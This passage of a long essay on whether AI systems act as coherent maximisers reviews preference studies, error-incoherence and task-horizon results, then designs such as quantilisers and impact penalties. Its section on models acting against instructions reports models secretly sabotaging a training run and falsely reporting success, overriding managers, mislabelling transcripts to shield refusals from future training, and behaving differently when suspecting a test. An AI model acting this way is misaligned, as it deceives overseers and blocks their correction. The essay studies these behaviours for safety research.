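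The method also hides some inconsistency. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". The researchers averaged the answers across both orders and counted such cases as indifference. They defend this by showing that the averaged answers fit a utility function much better. But a forced choice between "A" and "B" doesn't distinguish indifference from being unable to compare the options. Some of these cases could be what Thornley calls preferential gaps, and adding $10 to one of the two outcomes would be a simple way to check.

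One result is evidence against maximising. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. The answers of larger models were closer to a hyperbolic curve, in which a delay of t months divides the value of money by 1 + kt. People discount the future in roughly this way too, and it can make them change their minds merely because time has passed. With k = 0.1, a model would take $1,000 now over $1,080 in a month, because 1,080/1.1 ≈ 982. If both payments were a year further off, it would prefer the $1,080, because 1,080/2.3 ≈ 470 and 1,000/2.2 ≈ 455. If it applied the same curve afresh a year later, it would prefer the $1,000 again, so someone could charge it once to swap the $1,000 for the $1,080 and again to swap back.

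What the models value matters for premise 3 (the optimum). They valued human lives, but the relative values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models tended to give low utility to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion. They also gave lower utility than smaller models did to having their values changed, as we would expect from instrumental convergence, although the researchers say this does not show that current models resist such changes.

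If these utilities guided a powerful AI's actions, it would give some weight to human survival, which would support Christiano's argument for sparing people. But models' answers don't always match their actions, and this weakens both that reassurance and the evidence for premise 1.

### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that the way language models choose words prevents them from being fully consistent. A maximiser picks an action for the value of its consequences, whereas a next-word predictor picks the description of an action that is most likely to follow the prompt. A description can be likely for reasons unrelated to value, such as being a common phrase. Choosing between x and y, between y and z, and between z and x involves three different prompts, and predicting text doesn't force the three sets of probabilities to fit one set of utilities.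 Goldstein concludes that such a model's preferences must sometimes be circular, so a money pump could exploit it. He thinks this might help people keep control of such systems.

The argument is strongest for a model that has only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning changes which answers are likely, and it can make a good action more likely because it is good. Goldstein could reply that the model still produces its answers from probabilities, so the fit will never be perfect. That may be so, but the figure of less than 1% suggests that circular preferences are rare in simple comparisons. They also do little to protect people unless someone can find them and offer the right trades, a difficulty Bales raised about money pumps in general.

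### Preferences in newer models

Models newer than those of early 2025 also gave consistent answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports the same kind of test on seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and subject, the fitted utilities correctly predicted between 89% and 100% of the choices left out of the fitting, with an average of 94.4%. The researchers then used the fitted rankings in experiments on the models' behaviour and found the "utility-behavior gap" of the paper's subtitle.

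That gap is a serious problem for anyone who takes consistent answers as proof of premise 1, because a maximiser's utilities are supposed to determine what it does. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) similarly classes the preferences in *Utility Engineering* as stated ones, and instead studies which of two real tasks a model chooses. It also cites other work from 2026 that compared models' stated preferences with their choices and found only moderate consistency.

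Results from economics are more favourable to premise 1. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes tests of six conditions that economists place on rational choice, followed by a task in which models chose between investments. The models met three of the conditions perfectly or almost perfectly, including transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. The paper also reports that further training could give a model a particular economic preference, such as a chosen attitude to risk. So developers can choose part of a model's utility function, at least in this narrow setting. This is weak evidence against the view that training can't give a model the goal its developers want, though a preference for safe investments is much easier to specify and check than concern for people.

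Models can give inconsistent answers when asked for a number. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models how much a person with certain tastes would pay for flights, flats and hotels. If a traveller would pay $400 for one flight and $340 for another, she should want $60 to swap the first for the second. The models' judgements often broke such rules by a wide margin, and no single utility function could reproduce them. These were judgements about somebody else's preferences, so they are not direct evidence about the models' own. But an AI acting for a customer would have to rely on such judgements, and their inconsistency could lose the customer money in the way that coherence arguments describe.

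### Do models fail in a consistent direction?

A different approach is to look at what a model does when it goes wrong. An AI that was competently pursuing the wrong goal should miss its developers' target in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the target, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose the correct answer is 0 and a model tries the question four times:

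| The four answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2, 2, −2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the total error is 5, and variance makes up a fifth of it. Error incoherence is not the opposite of preference coherence, because a model could be high in both or low in both.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs that automatic tests could check, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions and software repairs, they used versions of the formula suited to probabilities and test results,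 based on the same idea.

Their clearest finding was that error incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. This could be because models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. Telling a model to think for longer, however, improved accuracy and in most models made errors slightly more consistent.

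Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors became less consistent or stayed about the same, and the researchers call the trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

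Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of the error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers they averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the last row of the table, averaging four independent attempts would cut the variance from 1 to 0.25 and error incoherence from 0.2 to about 0.06. An AI acting in the world can rarely average its attempts, because it can't take back a payment or an email and try again.

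In a summary for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add that a model may still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that it was trained for. They also note that their method requires a known correct answer, so it provides little evidence about open-ended or hidden goals.

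### What error incoherence leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on an AI safety forum, objects that the measure does not capture whether a model is pursuing a goal. Error incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it does not show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 scores almost 1, the maximum, even though it nearly always achieves its aim. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0, though it pursues no goal.

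The post also argues that incoherence tended to fall, rather than rise, with model size. In the paper's tests of Gemma 3, a family of Google models, error incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The post also objects to the experiment with imitation networks, because small networks missed the target through lack of skill, a kind of bias unrelated to having the wrong goal.

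One reader pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to be unpredictable. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors picks each move a third of the time, and a measure based on variation between runs would count that skill as noise. Another reader thought it obvious that harder tasks produce more random mistakes. That is a fair point about the comparison between questions, but it doesn't explain the difference between long and short attempts at the same question.

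One of the researchers replied that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that it concerned whether errors are the same from one sample to the next. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

The same discussion includes a partial defence. Many people who fear AI expect a model's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good aims. Such a model should act competently in a new situation but towards the wrong end, so its failures should be consistent. If failures are mostly random instead, that is some evidence against this expectation. The defender still called it "extremely weak evidence", and the post's author replied that a model hiding its aims would look friendly and erratic for as long as people were measuring it.

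For premise 1, the scatter of a model's errors shows how consistently it acts, but we can't infer its goals from the scatter alone. The results are more relevant to how close a model could get to its optimum. Random errors that build up over a long plan would make it hard for an AI to secure the last billionth of the available resources, and the forecast of extinction depends partly on the AI doing so.

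### How long a task can a model finish?

The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* date from 2025, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes on long tasks. METR, a research group in Berkeley, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long a skilled person takes over each. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results:

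| Model | Release | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The latest figures are very uncertain because the best models now solve some of METR's hardest tasks. For Opus 4.6, the range was 5 to 66 hours.

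Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew about 180-fold. Even if a larger share of the remaining errors is random, errors have become much rarer, which matters more to people who worry about competent AI. Current models can already stick to a purpose through work that takes a person more than a day, which bears on Ngo's suggestion that a model trained on short tasks might lose track of its purpose on long ones.

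Reliability is another matter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. If the model had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, its success rate on a task of t minutes would be

0.5^(t/289)

which is 80% at about 93 minutes. The real figure of 27 minutes means that the model failed on more short tasks than this formula predicts. Since the two curves meet at the 50% mark, it should also have succeeded on more of the very long ones. Its failures therefore seem to depend on the kind of task as well as on the length, as one would expect from a system with uneven skills.

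Lee points out that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas real jobs often involve other people and shifting aims. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on the writer Ramez Naam's website, uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in practice. It reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart would imply.

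Completing long tasks is evidence that models have goals in the weak sense described in *An artificially structured argument*, where a system only has to steer towards outcomes. It is only slight evidence for premise 1, because a person chose the outcome in each case and the task ended when the model reached it. A model that spends 12 hours repairing software may not care about the software after the task ends.

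### Models that act against their instructions

Researchers test whether models ever pursue unassigned goals by putting them in situations where their instructions conflict with something they might value. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with 14 recent models from six companies. Another AI played the people in each scenario and supplied the files, emails and messages the model could use.

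In one scenario, the model works for an AI company that plans to use training to remove a second model's ability to reflect on itself. The model has objected that the second model could no longer withdraw its consent, and its managers have overruled the objection. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. Gemini instead put a file of zeros where the training program expected the data. The training ran for three hours and changed nothing, and Gemini reported that the training had succeeded. It admitted what it had done only when a manager asked directly whether the job had used the approved data.

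Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. With so few runs, its true rate of hidden sabotage could be from about 34% to 74%. Kimi K2.6 hid what it did in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined. Open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 7, but both told the team.

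In another scenario, an AI company was about to publish a misleading claim about the safety of its product. Claude Opus 4.5 reported the problem to its managers, who told it to drop the matter. It later tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Opus 4.5 also couldn't post in a channel shared with other companies. It then gave a worried employee the evidence and helped her word a question, which she posted in that channel. This looks very like what Yudkowsky called the nearest unblocked strategy, in which an optimiser that finds one route closed takes the next best. But Opus 4.5 also warned the employee about the risk to her job and told her that it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. A machine with a single aim would not treat her this way if she were its only remaining means of achieving that aim.

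### A test that changes only the consequences

Stories like these are hard to interpret because so many details could have influenced the model. Lynch and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment with better controls. They showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, to do what its operator asked. Some of the refusals concerned experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others concerned mass surveillance. The models had to label each transcript according to whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

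In the standard version, the instructions said that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to behave this way. In the reversed version, they would use transcripts labelled "compliant" instead, so an honest label would no longer lead to training against the refusals. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same. The table gives the share of wrong labels for two Claude models, with 90 attempts in each case.

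| Version | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Reversed | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Standard, with a stricter definition of "non-compliant" | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Standard, with the option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

When the researchers left out the sentence about consequences, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time. In the standard version, models from other companies were much less affected. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. But the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to care about, so they warn against ranking the companies by these figures.

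This is the most direct evidence for premise 1 in current models, because the experiment changes only an action's consequences, and the models act differently when those change. Some of the Claude models also gave the expected consequences as their reason. These concerned the training of future models, which was outside the task and which nobody had asked them to protect.

The last two rows of the table count against the strict version of premise 1. A machine that cared only about preserving the refusals would have had the same reason to give a false label under any definition, and no reason to decline. But a clearer definition removed most of the false labels. Mythos Preview mostly refused to give either label, and Opus 4.8 gave the correct one 92% of the time. The models behaved as though they cared both about future training and about not saying something plainly false, with the balance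 depending on how much room the definition left for interpretation. This resembles Heylighen's picture of competing concerns that limit each other. A utility function with several terms could also describe it, but would have to give honesty considerable weight.

Models can also act on different concerns in different runs of the same scenario. In a simulation about a company founder who pays himself $35,000 and hides it from investors, GPT-5.5 altered the company's records for him in 13 of 20 runs. In one run, it recognised the problem and refused to send his misleading notice, while in another it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. A utility function defined over every detail of each run could fit all this behaviour, as one fits Shah's twitching robot, but it would not have helped anyone predict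 what GPT-5.5 would do next.

Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and adjusted them to particular models, so the rates do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that suspicion caused the sabotage.

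Real incidents don't raise that doubt about artificial scenarios, but their causes are harder to establish. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

In most of the simulations, the models had motives that many people would recognise, such as protecting fraud victims or an AI that might suffer. This is some evidence against the prediction that training will leave an AI with no concern for anyone. The results are less reassuring about control, because the models that acted on these concerns sometimes deceived the people in charge of them, and a more capable model with the same habits would be harder to catch.

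## Could a powerful AI be built that does not maximise?

The competing concerns that restrained some of these models came from training, and developers can't be sure that the next model will have them. It might be safer to design an AI from the start so that it doesn't push any score as high as it can. Such an AI has to be useful enough for people to want it, and its limits have to last as it becomes more capable.

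### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above a threshold, which a designer can put in either the utility function or the decision rule. If the threshold is in the utility function, so that nine paperclips score as much as nine million, the agent is still a maximiser. Like the robot with the cauldron, it will go to great lengths to make sure it gets its nine paperclips. If the threshold is in the decision rule, the agent accepts any plan with an expected utility of, say, 0.95 or more, and doesn't need to be more certain than that. But *Mild optimization*, a reference article on agents that don't try too hard, points out that this rule also accepts a plan with an expected utility of 0.99999999.

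A satisficer's behaviour therefore depends on how it chooses among the plans that pass its threshold. Choosing at random isn't obviously safe. In the earlier example with four end states, an agent could commit to A, or wait and then choose among B, C and D. If the rewards are random and a satisficer picks at random among the end states that pass its threshold, it is equally likely to pick any of the four. So it waits with probability 3/4, as a maximiser would. Turner has argued on similar grounds that satisficers tend to seek power too.

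Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, described a further problem for agents that can rewrite their own code. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E[U | a maximiser of U is at work] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U is at work]

If a satisficer's task is complicated and rewriting itself is easy, turning itself into a maximiser may be the simplest plan that meets its target. A commenter illustrated this with a game show. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss she gets eight, and if she wins she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. She would take the nine, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the nine and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally can reach her target only by becoming one.

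Other readers answered that if Sally could settle on a whole strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. A satisficer that already expects to meet its target also has no reason to change. So Armstrong's argument shows that the threshold rule gives a satisficer no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser, or to avoid building a separate one to do the job, but it doesn't show that every satisficer will become one.

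*Aspiration-based* designs are an attempt to fill this gap. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that has a target range for several quantities and never combines them into one score. A shopper might aim to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. Many plans would meet these targets, and the agent uses separate safety criteria to choose among them. Because the targets apply to averages, a coin flip between no fruit and twenty pieces would also meet the target of ten. Designers therefore have to write safety criteria that exclude such plans.

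Forethought, a research organisation, has discussed AIs that are risk-averse because they value each extra unit of resources less than the last. These would still be maximisers, but they would have less reason to gamble. Suppose an AI safely controls 1% of all resources and could attempt a revolt that would win it everything or leave it with nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 1%. If the value it places on resources grows with the square root of their amount, the chance must be above 10%. But a risk-averse AI would still take any resources it could get without risk.

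### Penalties for changing the world

In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky considered a robot that loses utility for every change it makes apart from filling the cauldron:

U = 1 − impact if the cauldron is full

U = 0 − impact if it is empty

This robot is also a maximiser, but its best plan should be one that changes little. However, impact is hard to measure. A measure that counts how many things an action disturbs fails once the robot learns about gravity, because every action disturbs every particle it can reach. A person who moves a hand, for example, changes the Moon's acceleration by about 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared. Every action then gets the same penalty, so the penalty no longer affects the robot's choices.

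A better measure adds up how far everything ends up from where it would have been:

impact of action a = Σᵢ |xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(nothing)|

Here xᵢ(a) is the value of some feature of the world after action a, and xᵢ(nothing) is its value if the robot does nothing. Yudkowsky described three ways this could fail.

One problem with penalising an AI for its impact is offsetting. An AI that cured cancer would change the number of deaths, and it could reduce its penalty by making sure that the patients died anyway. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, the robot puts it back on the belt to reduce the penalty.

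Turner and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on, instead of from the start. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe. But some offsetting is useful. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping may let in a wind that knocks over a vase. Under the new rule, the robot receives the whole penalty when it opens the door, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door again. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the field still needed a comparison that would allow useful offsetting and prevent the harmful kind.

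Yudkowsky's next example was the weather, which is so chaotic that a tiny disturbance now can make it completely different in a year. If any action will scatter the atmosphere's molecules to new places, an AI gains nothing by leaving them alone, and it might as well turn the carbon dioxide into building material. A designer can't solve this by adjusting the size of the penalty, because a large penalty stops the AI from ever acting and a small one allows serious damage. The measure would have to treat a hurricane differently from an ordinary change in the weather, which requires some idea of what people value, and the designer had hoped to avoid specifying that.

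The AI might also pretend to have done nothing. If it really had done nothing, people would believe that, so their surprise at its work counts as a change, which it can reduce by deceiving them.

Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing isn't always safe either. If an AI driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash.

Later measures count options instead of particles. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making situations unreachable, so breaking a vase is penalised more than moving it. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner helped to develop, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Gains in ability count as much as losses, which is meant to discourage the gathering of power that instrumental convergence predicts. Lindner and colleagues call the early results promising for some kinds of side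 effect.

All these agents still maximise a score minus a penalty, so a very capable one would search for any flaw in the penalty. *Mild optimization* therefore recommends combining a penalty with some way of making the agent try less hard. An agent that accepted a fairly low impact would be less likely to find a bizarre way of reducing it further.

### Picking at random from ordinary plans

A quantiliser is one proposal for an agent that tries less hard. Jessica Taylor invented it while working at MIRI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, uses the example of an AI that makes money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser would do this job in four steps:

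1. Start with the plans that human traders might make, each with the probability that a trader would choose it.
2. Rank the plans by expected utility, which here is profit.
3. Keep the best fraction q of them, measured by probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

With q = 1, the machine imitates traders. As q gets closer to zero, it behaves more like an agent that picks the most profitable plan any trader might make.

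Let D(a) be the probability that a trader chooses plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser does. Q(a) is zero for plans outside the best fraction. For plans inside it, the quantiliser divides D(a) by q so that the probabilities add up to 1 again, and a plan on the boundary may get a little less. So for every plan,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which can't be less than zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the plans gives

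Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the traders' expected harm. If one trader's plan in a million would crash the market and q is 0.01, the quantiliser's chance of causing a crash is at most

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in ten thousand. This is the worst case, in which every plan that causes a crash is among the most profitable 1%. If the single most profitable plan causes one, a maximiser chooses it every time. The designer doesn't need to know which plans are harmful, or to put any penalty for crashes in the utility function.

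The same inequality limits how useful the machine can be. If its profit estimates are accurate, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does about as well as someone who asks a couple of hundred traders for plans and uses the best one. But if a brilliant plan would occur to only one trader in a billion, the quantiliser picks it with probability at most 10⁻⁹/0.01, or one in ten million. To have an even chance of picking it, the machine needs a q of two billionths or less. The bound on the chance of a crash is then at least 500, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1. So a quantiliser can safely do somewhat better than people, but not by using plans that hardly anyone would think of.

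The protection also weakens with repetition. If a quantiliser makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, compared with about 1% for people making the same number of ordinary decisions. Quantilising each step of a plan separately is worse still, because a sequence of three unusual steps could become a million (100³) times as likely as it was among people. The machine can avoid this by choosing among whole plans. Kosoy (2018), in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, extended the method to decisions that unfold over many steps and found an efficient way to calculate them, assuming that harms at different steps are independent.

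### Is the base distribution safe?

The bound assumes that ordinary plans are rarely disastrous. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), the researcher Ryan Carey defends this assumption by saying that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, also shows that the guarantee from quantilising depends on the kind of error in the utility function. The guarantee is best when the function errs only by making some plans look better than they are. If the function can also overlook large benefits, the machine may discard the best plans, and quantilising loses that advantage over simple imitation.

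Carey tested quantilisers on three games with misleading scores. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned points for being far to the right, so an agent trained to maximise points stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to hop forward earned points for leaning, and leaned until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which players could trap the ball and collect points indefinitely. The quantilisers beat the maximisers at all three. They did clearly better than plain imitation of human players only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two games. The experiments support the claim that quantilising avoids the worst results of maximising, but give little sign that it improves much on copying people.

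Developers of language models already use a similar idea. During reinforcement learning, many of them subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard result, which is that the best policy under this penalty satisfies

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(R/β)

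where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, if one answer earns a point more than another, its odds against the other go up by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 never makes any action more than 100 times as likely.

Both methods depend on how trusted people would act, but in practice they can use only a model that imitates those people. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand because the situation is unlike any in its training data. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 may then take the action up to 10% of the time.

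Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this problem is serious for an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour. One such program behaves as people do until some unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the most reward. Earlier data can't rule it out, because until that event it makes the same predictions as the true explanation. If the event is simple to describe, the imitator has to give the program a non-negligible probability. A reward-seeking agent can therefore wait for such an event and then pursue its reward with only a small penalty. More data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep happening.

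Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model, Mixtral, by reinforcement learning with the usual penalty. It learned to exploit simple behaviour that the original model had been reluctant to rule out, a result they call bad but not catastrophic. They say present systems are too weak to show the full failure. Their remedy is an imitator that asks a person for help whenever it is uncertain, but nobody has the tools to test this yet, because the ideal version would take an impossible amount of calculation.

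Forethought's discussion also calls it an open problem how one would train a quantiliser at all.

### Refusing certain means

A quantiliser avoids terrible plans because they are rare. An agent could also avoid them because it objects to them. Shah's twitching robot showed that a utility function over whole histories can fit any behaviour, and a designer can use the same freedom to describe something useful. Take a trading program P that maximises profit and would break the law to do so. A second program could have this utility function:

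- If P's next trade would be legal, making that trade scores 1 and anything else scores 0.
- If it would be illegal, making no trade scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

The second program trades as skilfully as P whenever P would stay within the law, but it never accepts an illegal trade, however large the profit. Its preferences fit a single utility function, so it does not need to change them to be coherent. Preferences over histories can also include rules that require memory, such as never being the first to break an agreement. And an agent can be very capable even if its preferences cover only a small part of the world, as a chess program's do.

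Such agents would fit premise 1 without supporting premise 3 (the optimum). They would be hard to train in practice, because a firm sees its profits every day, while a court may take years to decide that a trade was illegal. Developers could train P first and then train a second model to copy P except when P breaks a rule. That might roughly double the expense, and it would not help if P is already dangerous during its own training. The rule also has to cover indirect means, since a program that only refuses to make illegal trades itself might pay someone else to make them.

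Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes constraints that no amount of good can outweigh. The main obstacle is risk. In the same talk, Yudkowsky recalled Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The computer scientist Peter Norvig had observed that the other laws would never matter, because there is always some tiny chance that somebody will come to harm. Barrington's rule deals with tiny chances by rounding:

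1. For each action, calculate the expected violation of duty, such as the expected number of people the AI would kill.
2. Round this to the nearest multiple of some number n.
3. Among the actions with the smallest rounded violation, take the one with the highest expected value.

Barrington rounds the expected harm rather than the probability, so that a small chance of enormous harm still counts. If n is 0.001, the expected harm from a drive to the supermarket with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone rounds to zero, so the AI may make the drive. The same chance of killing a billion people is an expected 100 deaths, which doesn't round to zero.

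He argues that the constraint would seldom block anything people want. An AI that concludes the best plan is to kill millions is far more likely to have bad goals or faulty reasoning than to be right. The constraint might also solve a problem with off switches. Yudkowsky had considered a robot that gets utility for filling a cauldron while its off button is unpressed, and for suspending itself once the button is pressed. If suspension scores higher, the robot tries to get someone to press the button. If filling the cauldron scores higher, it tries to stop them. When researchers balanced the two exactly, the robot behaved as though nobody would ever press the button. Barrington's AI doesn't need this balance because, even if it prefers that nobody press the button, it has a duty not to interfere and another to obey.

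Loopholes are the main weakness, as Barrington recognises. An AI that must not kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves. It could also split a forbidden risk into small ones. If n is 0.001, an action with a 0.0004 chance of killing someone rounds to zero, but 2,500 such actions would kill one person on average. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the risks add up.

He describes two ways to train such an AI. One is to punish it for taking an unacceptable risk even when the result is good, as with a painkiller that cures a headache but had a 50% chance of killing the patient. The other is to train a maximiser that proposes actions and a separate vetoer that blocks dangerous ones. He expects the maximiser to learn that forbidden proposals are worthless. That seems right for proposals the vetoer reliably catches, but the maximiser would also learn to value any harmful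 proposal that the vetoer wrongly allows. If the vetoer misses one harmful plan in 10,000 and the maximiser searches a million harmful plans, about 100 will pass.

### Would the limits last?

Many defenders of the argument expect limited designs to become maximisers, partly because a capable agent may be able to redesign itself. *Mild optimization* distinguishes an agent that would approve of staying as it is from one that would also reject becoming something else. A satisficer meets only the first condition, so it might accept becoming a maximiser. Arbital's *Other-izing* finds the same fault in an agent that changes its policy only when it finds a better one, and lists finding a stable alternative to maximising as an open problem.

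Taylor's design does somewhat better, according to MIRI's summary, because it would be bizarre for a person to hand a decision over to a maximiser, so a quantiliser would rarely do it. But this depends on whom the quantiliser imitates. People at AI companies launch powerful programs every day, so building another might be quite normal for a quantiliser based on their behaviour.

The evidence for this pressure is mostly reasoning about idealised agents, which can also support the critics. Just as a paperclip maximiser would protect its goal, an agent that really objects to deceiving people would refuse a change that made it deceptive. A vetoer attached to a maximiser has no such protection, because the maximiser would do better without it. People have both kinds of limit. Someone may resent needing a manager's permission but not want to lose the urge to be kind to their partner. It is unclear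 which kind training would produce, and an AI might behave the same way in either case until it had the chance to remove the limit.

Coherence could be another pressure towards maximising. Barrington admits that his agents fit no expected utility function, and gives the example of Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. If his rule permits a 1% risk of killing, he should pull the trigger when enough lives are at stake. Yet if he knew which chamber was loaded, he would refuse whichever it was, because he would either be certain to kill Amber or frighten her for nothing.

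Barrington replies that this isn't a failure by Ronnie's own standards, since Ronnie doesn't judge his actions only by their results. He adds that training which never rewards a violation of duty gives an AI no incentive to drop its duties, which answers the claim that training would remove them. But Ronnie would also pay not to find out which chamber was loaded, because knowing would prevent him from saving the others. An AI that avoids free information has some reason to change its rule, though only in cases near the limit of acceptable risk.

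Competition might lead companies to loosen an AI's limits, even if no AI rewrites itself. A company that lowers its quantiliser's q from 0.01 to 0.0001 gets better plans, but the bound on expected harm rises from 100 to 10,000 times the ordinary level. The change may cause no immediate harm, and the company's rivals then have a reason to do the same.

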